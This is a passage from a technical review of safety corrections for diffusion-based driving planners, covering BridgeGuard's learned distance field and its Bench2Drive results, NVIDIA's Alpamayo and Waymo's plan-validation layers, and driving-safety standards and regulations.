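$$p^{\Omega}(x,t)\propto p(x,t)\,e^{-\gamma(t)\,\ell(x)}.$$

Suppose one plan in ten has a distance of 0.1 and the others have a distance of zero. The unsafe share is still 9 per cent at $\gamma=1$ and about one in 200,000 at $\gamma=100$. It reaches zero only in the limit $\gamma\to\infty$, so any fixed guidance weight leaves it above zero.

But a sampler that follows these scores does not necessarily produce samples from this distribution. The tilted distributions at different noise levels are not, in general, noisy versions of one final distribution, so the sampler's distribution can lag behind them. Naderiparizi and colleagues say that their method does not guarantee a sample inside the set.

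In tests of manual bridges on generated traffic scenes with up to 25 vehicles, an ordinary diffusion model broke a rule in 23.00 per cent of scenes. Adding the bridge without further training eliminated the violations, but the model then fitted real traffic much worse. Fine-tuning the model with the bridge, and with the bridge's gradient as an extra input, cut violations to 0.10 per cent of scenes and almost restored the original fit. The paper warns that the method needs a good deal of hand-tuning and that a badly tuned version can produce samples that are "safe" but useless. BridgeGuard keeps its planner frozen, like the variant that fitted real traffic poorly, so it needs another way to keep the plans realistic.

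### The preset schedule and a Lagrange multiplier

$\gamma$ depends only on the noise level, so it gives a plan that has been unsafe for ten steps the same weight as one that has just become unsafe. A Lagrange multiplier, by contrast, rises while a plan breaks the limit.

One advantage of the preset weight is that it only has to be large enough. In the parked-car example, where comfort favours a clearance of 0.4 metres and the limit is one metre, the right multiplier is 1.2. If the distance is the shortfall $\max(0,1-x)$, every weight above 1.2 also gives a clearance of exactly one metre, because the push stops at the limit. A schedule that ends above 1.2 therefore works both here and in a scene where the right multiplier is 0.4. A dual update would have to search for the right multiplier in each scene, and a sampler with 20 steps may stop before finding it.

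The disadvantage appears with finite steps. If each step moves the plan by 0.01 times the push, a weight of 100 moves a point from just short of the limit to a metre past it. Liang and colleagues suggested removing the remaining violations with schedules that depend on the current sample, and their later method, IMCD, learns such a schedule.

BridgeGuard uses $\gamma(t)=1/(t+\epsilon)$ with a small positive $\epsilon$, which caps the weight at $1/\epsilon$. As with guidance in Diffusion Planner, the correction shifts the clean estimate by the change in the score times $\sigma_t^2/\alpha_t$. With BridgeDrive's noise schedule, and ignoring $\epsilon$, the weight times this factor is 0.60 at $t=0.5$, 0.20 at $t=0.1$ and 0.11 at $t=0.01$. For the same gradient, late corrections therefore move the clean estimate less than early ones, even though the weight grows. The ideal process makes infinitely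 many corrections, which together can remove any violation, but 20 steps can move the plan only a limited distance.

### Learning the field from sensor features

DistanceFieldNet, the network that supplies $\ell$, takes in a 64-by-64 grid of features from BridgeDrive's perception system that describes the surroundings as seen from above. Given a position and a time up to half a second ahead, it returns a number measuring how far that position intrudes into an obstacle. The software sums these numbers over all the checked points and follows the gradient of the sum.

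For the training labels, Qiu and colleagues use the obstacles' true sizes in the simulator and assume that each obstacle keeps its current velocity and heading. Once trained, the network no longer needs obstacle sizes or positions.

The training points must include unsafe ones because an expert driver's path lies almost entirely where the distance is zero. A network trained only on that path could fit it nearly perfectly by always returning zero, and would then never correct anything. Qiu and colleagues sample 20 points per scene from two randomly chosen anchors. Many anchors run through other vehicles or across occupied lanes. They train the network to match both the distance and its spatial gradient, because only the gradient moves the plan.

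The learned field is an approximation. Its output formula keeps every value strictly between zero and $\pi/2$, so the learned distance is never exactly zero, even on an empty road. The network also uses the same features as the planner, so if the perception system leaves no trace of a pedestrian in the grid, both the planner and its safety check miss the pedestrian.

Training the network took about 190 GPU hours, while training BridgeDrive's denoiser and classifier took about ten hours on the same type of GPU once the perception system was ready.

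### Correcting a curve instead of separate points

If the gradient moved each planned point separately, it could bend the path in ways that no car can follow. With points a metre apart, moving one of them 30 centimetres to the left would make the path turn 17 degrees left, then 33 degrees right a metre later, then 17 degrees left again. BridgeGuard therefore fits a curve to the current estimate of the clean path,

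$$y(x)=\eta_1x+\eta_2x^2+\eta_4x^4,$$

where $x$ is the distance ahead and $y$ the sideways offset. It then changes only the three coefficients:

$$\eta\leftarrow\eta-\alpha(t)\,W\,\nabla_\eta\,\ell,$$

with $\alpha(t)$ combining the schedule and the conversion factor, and $W$ a small constant. Finally, the software places new points along the corrected curve and continues denoising.

The result is smooth, but the fourth-power term responds most strongly to points far ahead. If $x$ is in metres, a push that moves a point five metres ahead by 10 centimetres also moves the point ten metres ahead by 1.6 metres. Later denoising steps can undo some of this, and the car replans before it gets that far. A correction can also change the slope at $x=0$, requiring the car to change heading instantly.

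Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that three coefficients limit the available corrections and may leave out some drivable paths. They also note that the gradient can be very small deep inside an obstacle. For example, if the distance were one minus the left-hand side of the superellipse formula, the gradient halfway between a car's centre line and its side would be 1/128 of the gradient at the side. At the exact centre it would be zero, so a path aimed straight through the middle of a vehicle would get the weakest correction.

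BridgeGuard changes the steering but never the target speed, whereas PC-Diffuser lowers the speed and keeps the steering. BridgeGuard can steer around a parked car, but it relies on the original planner for all braking, including for a pedestrian when there is no room on either side.

### What the theorem proves

Qiu and colleagues give conditions under which a manual bridge ends in the safe set with probability one, which the earlier work had not done in a form suited to driving. The main condition must hold at every noise level:

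$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(x_t)\big]\le\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\nabla\ell(x_t)\rVert^2\big].$$

On average, plans that are far from safe must therefore also have a strong gradient back toward safety. No smooth, bounded distance function can satisfy this at every point, because its gradient is zero wherever the distance is greatest. The condition can still hold on average if few plans pass through such points.

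The theorem also needs five assumptions:

- The distance function does not change with the noise level.
- Its gradient and curvature are bounded.
- As $t$ approaches zero, the rest of the planner's motion grows no faster than $t^{-q}$ for some $q<1$, and the noise added per unit of time stays bounded.
- The weight is at least $\kappa/t$ near the end, for some $\kappa>0$.
- All the terms behave well away from the end.

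The proof compares the correction with everything else that moves the plan. It uses the factor $\zeta(t)=\exp\int_t^T\gamma(s)\,ds$, which measures how much correction has accumulated since the start, at $t=T$. With a weight of $\kappa/t$, this factor grows without bound, like $t^{-\kappa}$, as $t$ approaches 0. The other motion grows more slowly, so the average violation goes to zero.

The theorem's conclusion does not carry over to the software. Qiu and colleagues state that it covers an idealised process in continuous time and does not directly guarantee safety for the learned field or the finite corrections. Their schedule also breaks the fourth assumption, because $1/(t+\epsilon)$ stays finite as $t$ approaches 0, while $\kappa/t$ does not. The theorem describes a random process that moves all the points freely, whereas BridgeDrive's sampler adds no fresh noise and BridgeGuard's corrections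 change only three coefficients. Even a perfect implementation would guarantee only that the planned points avoid the predicted footprints for half a second.

### Results on Bench2Drive

Qiu and colleagues report the following scores.

| Planner | Driving score | Success rate | Successful routes (of 220) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BridgeDrive | 87.99 | 74.99% | 165 |
| BridgeDrive with BridgeGuard | 90.88 | 76.36% | 168 |
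| DiffusionDrive, separate speed | 80.79 | 58.18% | 128 |
| DiffusionDrive with BridgeGuard | 90.46 | 74.09% | 163 |

DiffusionDrive's gain of 35 routes is unlikely to be chance, since it is about 3.6 times the standard error of the difference even if the two runs are treated as independent. Qiu and colleagues suggest that DiffusionDrive gained more because it collided more often without the correction. With the correction, it performs about as well as BridgeDrive does without it, so the correction may mostly prevent mistakes that BridgeDrive already avoids.

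The gain of three routes for BridgeDrive is well within sampling error, since the standard error of a single success rate near 75 per cent is 2.9 points. Even if BridgeGuard passed every route that BridgeDrive passed and three more, a sign test would give a one-in-four chance of a split that lopsided between equally good planners. Training the same planner again can make a larger difference. *MOVER* (2026) reports success rates of 78.18 and 75.91 per cent for two training runs of one method, a gap of five routes. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) notes that the CARLA simulator can also produce different outcomes with the same random seed for traffic.

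The success gain looks smaller still in Qiu and colleagues' own repeated runs, which varied the points used to train the distance network. The first row below is BridgeDrive without correction, which Liu and colleagues ran with three random seeds.

| Training points per scene | Driving score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 87.99 ± 0.67 | 74.99 ± 1.35% |
| 10 from the expert's path | 89.17 ± 0.68 | 70.23 ± 2.25% |
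| 10 from one anchor | 89.67 ± 0.23 | 72.73 ± 1.93% |
| 20 from two anchors | 90.96 ± 0.34 | 75.23 ± 0.96% |
| 100 from ten anchors | 90.69 ± 0.01 | 73.41 ± 0.96% |

The main results use the version with 20 points. Its average success rate is only 0.24 percentage points above that of BridgeDrive without correction, or about half a route. The mean and spread fit two runs with 164 and 167 successes, so the run with 168 was probably separate. The other three versions had lower success rates than BridgeDrive without correction. Training on the expert's path alone gave the lowest rate, which fits the argument for including unsafe points.

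The driving score is better evidence for BridgeGuard. It rose by about three points, several times the spread between runs, while the success rate hardly changed. If successful routes score 100, the average score on failed routes rose from about 52 to 64. A single vehicle collision lowers a route's score to 60. BridgeGuard apparently reduced the severity of BridgeDrive's failures more than their number, perhaps by preventing some of the collisions on routes with several infractions.

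### Which failures remain

Qiu and colleagues' only skill-by-skill comparison is between their standard curve and a simpler one without the fourth-power term. Liu and colleagues' figures for plain BridgeDrive give a more informative comparison.

| Skill | BridgeDrive | With BridgeGuard | With BridgeGuard, simpler curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | 69.92% | 73.75% | 75.00% |
| Overtaking | 66.67% | 68.89% | 60.00% |
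| Emergency braking | 90.00% | 85.00% | 78.33% |
| Giving way | 50.00% | 30.00% | 20.00% |
| Traffic signs | 89.47% | 91.05% | 90.53% |
| Mean | 73.15% | 69.74% | 64.77% |

BridgeGuard lowered the mean skill score by 3.4 points, mostly because the car succeeded less often at giving way. There were only about ten giving-way routes, so the drop from five successes to three could be chance. The emergency braking percentages are consistent with three fewer successes in a group of 60 routes. Both skills depend on slowing down, which a path correction cannot make the car do. A changed path could even make things worse by letting the car pass a vehicle it should have waited for.

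Qiu and colleagues describe two examples in which the correction helps. In an unprotected left turn, BridgeDrive hits an oncoming vehicle, while BridgeGuard steers around it. In a change across several lanes, BridgeDrive enters an occupied lane, while BridgeGuard lets the other vehicle pass and then merges. The correction does not change the target speed, so any slowing must come from the planner, which may choose a lower speed once the corrected path has put the car in a different position.

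BridgeDrive also fails when it starts to overtake at the wrong moment. It should abandon the manoeuvre if a car is coming the other way, but its training data contain almost no examples of this, because the rule-based expert that produced the data had access to the exact positions of all traffic and overtook only when it had enough room. BridgeGuard's half-second check is too short to detect that an oncoming car 50 metres away makes overtaking unsafe.

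### Better training data and the cost of the check

Better driving data helped BridgeDrive much more than the safety correction did. Liu and colleagues also trained it on LEAD, a dataset whose expert driver relies less on information that the learner lacks. That version uses LEAD's perception system and takes its speed from LEAD's planner. Its success rate was 89.25 per cent, over 14 points higher than before. Adding BridgeGuard raised the rate to 89.78 per cent, about one more successful route, and the driving score from 96.34 to 96.76. Both gains are about as large as the variation between runs. Qiu and colleagues say the gain is small because the better data leave fewer dangerous failures to correct.

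BridgeDrive takes 0.10 seconds per plan. Most of that time goes to perception and to relating the path to the scene, so extra denoising steps add little time. BridgeGuard is likely to slow planning noticeably, because it evaluates the distance network and its gradient during denoising and compares each point it checks with all 4,096 cells of the feature grid. Qiu and colleagues do not report a run time, so it is unclear whether the corrected planner can still produce ten plans a second.

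## Generated plans in cars on public roads

Nearly all the evidence for the safety methods described so far comes from simulators. On public roads, the best-documented generated plans come from Alpamayo, NVIDIA's family of driving models. Its planner uses flow matching, a method closely related to diffusion, and NVIDIA has tested it in city traffic. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, publishes less about how its cars generate plans but describes a separate system that checks them.

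### Alpamayo's trajectory decoder

NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes the model that NVIDIA now calls Alpamayo 1, the first in its family. The model takes in camera images and the car's recent motion and writes a short explanation of what the car should do and why. A smaller network, the action decoder, then turns random noise into 64 pairs of accelerations and curvatures (how sharply the path bends), one pair for each tenth of a second.

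*Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) gives the training rule. It mixes the recorded controls $a$ with noise $\varepsilon$ and trains a network $v_\phi$ to predict the direction from the noise to the controls:

$$z_t=(1-t)\,\varepsilon+t\,a,\qquad v_t^*=a-\varepsilon .$$

Here $t$ runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for the clean plan, the opposite of Diffusion Planner's convention. The sampler starts from noise and takes five steps of $z_{t+0.2}=z_t+0.2\,v_\phi$. At each step the network's estimate of the clean plan is $z_t+(1-t)\,v_\phi$, so a check that corrects this estimate, as PC-Diffuser's does, could in principle work with this decoder.

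A simple vehicle model converts the controls into positions, so the path cannot jump sideways. The path can still require more grip than tyres have, since a curvature of 0.1 per metre at 20 metres per second gives a sideways acceleration of 40 metres per second squared. Small errors also grow along the path. If the curvature is 0.001 per metre too high throughout, a car at 10 metres per second ends up about two metres to one side after 6.4 seconds. A limit on position therefore mostly corrects the early steering, which the car carries out before it replans.

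NVIDIA compared this flow-matching decoder with a model of the same size that outputs the trajectory as a sequence of tokens, as a language model outputs words. The flow-matching version drove 1.27 kilometres between at-fault events in simulation, and the token version drove 0.59. Acceleration stayed within a comfortable range in 97 per cent of the flow-matching version's trajectories and 44 per cent of the token version's.

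### Closed-loop results in AlpaSim

AlpaSim, NVIDIA's open-source simulator, reconstructs recorded drives as three-dimensional scenes and renders new camera images when the car leaves the recorded path. For *Alpamayo-R1*, NVIDIA used 75 difficult 20-second scenes in which other road users repeated their recorded movements. The baseline model was fine-tuned on the same data but wrote no explanation.

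| | Without explanation | Alpamayo-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes with a road departure | 17.0 ± 3.0% | 11.0 ± 2.0% |
| Scenes with a close encounter | 4.0 ± 3.0% | 3.0 ± 2.0% |
| Kilometres between events | 0.38 ± 0.04 | 0.50 ± 0.08 |
| Kilometres between at-fault events | 0.86 ± 0.11 | 0.87 ± 0.18 |

The fall in road departures is fairly convincing. The fall in close encounters is about one scene, which is smaller than the spread. The at-fault score hardly changed, and it does not fit the other rows. NVIDIA defines it as the same distance, but leaving out close encounters from behind. Most events were road departures, so leaving out those encounters could raise the baseline's 0.38 to at most about 0.47, not the reported 0.86. The score was probably computed by a different rule from the printed one.

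NVIDIA also excluded events in which the car was more than four metres from the recorded path, because the rendered images become unreliable there. This is sensible, but it can leave out crashes that happen after the car makes a serious driving error.

The model's safety training resembles that of DiffusionDriveV2. During reinforcement learning, NVIDIA scored each plan on its distance from the human driver's path, its smoothness and whether it collided, with a fixed weight on each. Adding this score to rewards for good explanations cut the close-encounter rate of the most likely plans from 6.2 to 3.7 per cent on recorded data.

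Newer Alpamayo models drove farther between events on reconstructed scenes, according to a fact sheet from NVIDIA (2026). Alpamayo 1 drove 0.73 kilometres, Alpamayo 1.5 drove 1.37 ± 0.10 and Alpamayo 2 Super drove 1.50 ± 0.13, though the last two results are too close to rank. The fact sheet also lists a 35 per cent reduction in close encounters for Alpamayo-R1, but the original paper reports that figure for road departures.

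### A small open model ahead of Alpamayo

On 2 November 2026, KE:SAI released a model that scored higher in AlpaSim than NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1 and 1.5. It has 68 million parameters, compared with 10 billion for each Alpamayo model. KE:SAI trained it in under a day on one machine with eight graphics processors, using about 1,800 hours of public driving data. NVIDIA trained its models on 80,000 hours of private data.

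KE:SAI also uses flow matching, so the result is not evidence against generated plans. It attributes much of the performance to the order of training. The network first learns to interpret images, then to drive with the car's speed as an input, and only then to follow points on the route. Otherwise, it could learn to keep the car's current speed and brake too late. Zheng and colleagues suspected a similar shortcut when extra inputs about the car's motion lowered Diffusion Planner's score.

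The result reflects the benchmark as much as the models. KE:SAI's model uses only a front camera, so it cannot detect a car approaching from behind in the next lane. Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 use four cameras by default, two of them covering the sides. If a front camera is enough to win, AlpaSim probably has few scenes that depend on a side or rear view, or gives them little weight. KE:SAI also trained its model on about seven hours of AlpaSim's reconstructed scenes, which resemble the images in the test. The model can receive points on the route up to 80 metres ahead, whereas Alpamayo 1 takes no navigation guidance. If KE:SAI supplied those points in AlpaSim, they would have helped at junctions.

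The scoring software has had faults too. In October, NVIDIA's *AlpaSim E2E Closed Loop Challenge* (2026), a competition that KE:SAI co-hosts, corrected an error that had produced false failures and rescored every official result. An earlier version recorded violations in some scenes even when a car followed the human driver's path exactly. A difference between two models' AlpaSim scores is useful for choosing which to develop further, but it is weak evidence of which would crash less on a road.

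### The road test and the production car

NVIDIA reports that a test car running Alpamayo-R1 handled complex city traffic without human intervention. NVIDIA does not give the mileage, the number of drives or details of any separate check on the plans, so the test shows that the model can drive a real car but not how often it would crash. On a workstation graphics card, the model took 99 milliseconds to produce one plan, including 70 to write the explanation and less than nine to generate the trajectory.

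The published Alpamayo models are not the software in customers' cars. According to the fact sheet, they are teacher models that run in data centres, and carmakers use them to train smaller models for the car, a process called distillation. NVIDIA expects the first production cars with distilled Alpamayo models around late 2026 or early 2027. However, its product page for DRIVE AV, the driving software it supplies to carmakers, describes Alpamayo as already deployed in that software, which may mean a distilled version. Tests of the teacher do not cover the distilled model, which could make different mistakes or generate its trajectories by another method.

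The Mercedes-Benz CLA, the first car with DRIVE AV, has a separate safety system. According to NVIDIA's announcement of the car, an end-to-end AI system does the core driving and a parallel "classical" system adds guardrails. Ali Kani writes in *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety* that the two systems provide redundancy in sensing, planning and execution. NVIDIA does not specify in either account whether the AI system uses diffusion, flow matching or something else.

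The CLA offers Level 2 driving, so the driver is also a check on the system and must supervise and remain responsible. NVIDIA describes the same pairing of AI and classical systems for a future Mercedes S-Class designed for Level 4. At that level, the car must handle its own failures within set conditions, so the classical system can no longer rely on a person to take over.

### How the car chooses a plan

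Alpamayo generates one trajectory by default, according to *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026), although developers can raise the number. With only one trajectory, the random starting noise determines whatever the scene and the explanation do not. The accuracy figures that NVIDIA reports for its models use the best of six trajectories, meaning the one closest to the path the human driver later took. A car on the road has no such path for comparison, so to choose among several trajectories it needs a selector like DiffusionDriveV2's or a set of scoring rules.

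The decoder uses the written explanation as an input, so the explanation influences the choice of trajectory, but it is less useful as a check. After training that rewarded agreement between words and motion, the explanation and the trajectory matched in 83 per cent of cases, up from 62 per cent. In some of the remaining 17 per cent, the matching software could not identify a decision in the explanation. Even so, a monitor that approved a plan because its explanation included "yield" would sometimes approve a car that was not yielding.

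In NVIDIA's production design, a "policy and safety evaluator" chooses between the AI system and the classical one, chief executive Jensen Huang told the CES trade show in January 2026 (TechInformed, 2026). When confidence is low, the car falls back on the simpler classical system. Ksenia Se, who interviewed Kani during a ride in the CLA, gives an example in which the AI system finds a gap and plans a right turn at a red light, and the classical system blocks the turn where the law forbids it.

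Neither account explains how the evaluator measures confidence. With a diffusion planner, it could draw many plans and measure how much they differ, but the amount of disagreement doesn't reliably indicate danger. In the crate example, half the plans go left and half go right, and both routes are safe. A planner that has failed to detect a pedestrian could produce a hundred nearly identical plans, all of them dangerous.

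The fallback also has to take over in time. If the evaluator rejects a plan when the car is 15 metres from an obstacle and travelling at 20 metres per second, the classical system cannot stop before the obstacle, because hard braking takes 25 metres. The evaluator therefore has to check whether the classical system would still have a safe plan a moment later, much as DualShield's value function does for a worst-case driver.

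### Waymo's validation layer

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a similar design, in which a "generative ML model" produces trajectories and a separate validation layer in the car verifies them. Waymo does not say whether the model uses diffusion.

According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the checking layer tests every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws. The layer is partly learned, using reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI. Waymo calls it a hard backstop but does not explain what the car does after the layer rejects a trajectory, such as braking, requesting another plan or following a stored one.

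The layer may also share some errors with the planner. In Waymo's 2025 description, one network, the World Decoder, predicts other road users' movements, generates the car's trajectories and produces signals for validating them. If another car is missing from that network's output, the planner may drive towards it and the validation signals may show a clear road. Waymo also says the layer is independent, so it presumably has other inputs, but the descriptions do not list them.

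A safety check can let through many more dangerous plans if it relies on the same sensors as the planner. Suppose a planner makes a dangerous plan once in 1,000 miles and the check misses one in 1,000 of those plans. If the misses are random, a dangerous plan gets through once in a million miles. But if 5 per cent of the dangerous plans happen because the sensors failed to register an object, the check misses those plans too, and a dangerous plan gets through about once in 20,000 miles.

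| System | How it generates plans | What checks them |
|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo-R1 test car | Flow matching | Not stated |
| Mercedes-Benz CLA | End-to-end AI, method not stated | Classical safety system and the driver |
| Waymo taxis | Generative model, type not stated | Separate validation layer, partly learned |

Waymo argues that the separate validation layer is essential. Its head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, said that purely end-to-end systems did not meet its safety bar at the scale on which it operates, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). The article names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as companies that take the end-to-end approach, but does not describe how their systems generate plans or what checks them. It also notes that the standards Waymo favours suit a company with its head start. Waymo reported in 2025 that it had less than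 a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers over 100 million miles. This supports the safety of the whole system, but does not show how many crashes the validation layer prevented.

### What standards and rules ask for

Car makers have long followed ISO 26262, a standard for hazards that arise when electronics or software malfunction. But a generated plan can cause a crash even when nothing malfunctions and the network does what it was trained to do. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers this kind of hazard under the name "safety of the intended functionality". Developers who follow it look for conditions that trigger unsafe behaviour, reduce the risk, and show that the remaining risk is acceptable, including risk from conditions nobody has yet identified. For a diffusion planner, a rare manoeuvre missing from the training data would be such a condition.

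ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance for AI components, including their safety requirements, training data and the argument that they are safe enough. UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020, requires a safety case for the whole autonomous product but sets no limit on its crash rate. All of these standards, including ISO 26262, are voluntary unless a contract or regulation makes them mandatory.

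Favaro, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues at Waymo define a safety case as a formal explanation, supported by evidence, of how a company decides that its system is safe enough to drive without a human. It covers the system, how it was developed, the measures used to test it and the results. Waymo (2023) wants US national regulation to use safety cases.

UN vehicle regulations are binding in the countries that apply them, which include most of Europe and Japan but not the United States. Regulation 171 covers driver assistance of the CLA's kind. Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, and it sets a limit that applies to individual events. When a slower car cuts in, the automated car must avoid a collision if the time to collision exceeds

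$$\frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{2\times 6\ \text{m/s}^2}+0.35\ \text{s},$$

where $v_{\text{rel}}$ is the closing speed, provided that the other car holds its speed and its sideways movement was visible for long enough. The formula describes a car that starts braking after 0.35 seconds and slows at 6 metres per second squared. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the threshold is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of about 12 metres.

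The UN forum for vehicle regulations scheduled a vote for June 2026 on a broader rule for automated driving systems. The draft relies on a safety case, an audit of the company's safety management, tests, and reports from cars in use.

Certificates for a car's components do not establish that its plans are safe, because a certified operating system will run a dangerous plan as reliably as a safe one. Kani lists a certificate for NVIDIA's cybersecurity process, another for its operating system under ISO 26262, and a UN assessment of complex electronics. NVIDIA also runs an accredited laboratory that inspects partners' systems against ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and Regulations 157 and 171, among others.

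### Average limits and simulated crash rates as evidence

A safety case can use a limit on an average, because an acceptable level of risk is itself an average. But training usually limits a different average from the one that matters, which is the crash rate on the roads where the car will drive. A Lagrange multiplier limits the average value of a cost function over the training scenes, or over random plans in one scene, so safe plans can offset dangerous ones.

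At 20 plans a second and 10 metres per second, a car makes about 3,200 plans per mile. If every bad plan caused a crash, keeping to one crash in a million miles would allow one bad plan in 3.2 billion. Most bad plans do no harm, so the acceptable rate is higher, but it is still far too low to measure in any training batch.

Averages are even less adequate for Regulation 157's cut-in rule, because a car that avoids 99 collisions above the threshold and causes one has broken the rule, however good its mean clearance. A per-sample constraint or a filter on each plan has the right form for such a rule, but its braking assumptions must also match the regulation's. By the regulation's braking figures, a car closing at 20 metres per second needs a gap of about 40 metres, twice what PC-Diffuser's condition accepts when its constant is 1 per second.

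A simulated collision rate is more direct evidence, but if $n$ independent scenes produce no collisions, a true rate of up to about $3/n$ is still plausible. The evidence is also only as good as the simulator's predictions of real driving. Waymo can check those predictions by comparing simulated and real drives, but a research group with 75 or 913 scenes cannot. However, Waymo derives its planner, its simulator and the automated critic that grades the driving from one foundation model, so all three could miss a kind of pedestrian behaviour that the model does not represent. Waymo reduces this risk by also using expert judgement and real driverless miles.

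The check is easier to test than the whole car. Engineers can produce unsafe plans on purpose, for example with the adversarial guidance that Pal and colleagues used, and count how many the check lets through. If it stops 3,000 independent unsafe plans in a row, its miss rate for plans of that kind is probably below one in 1,000. The test would not cover objects that the sensors fail to detect, so engineers would also have to repeat it with real objects removed from the check's inputs. NVIDIA and Waymo give no such miss rate in their descriptions of these systems.
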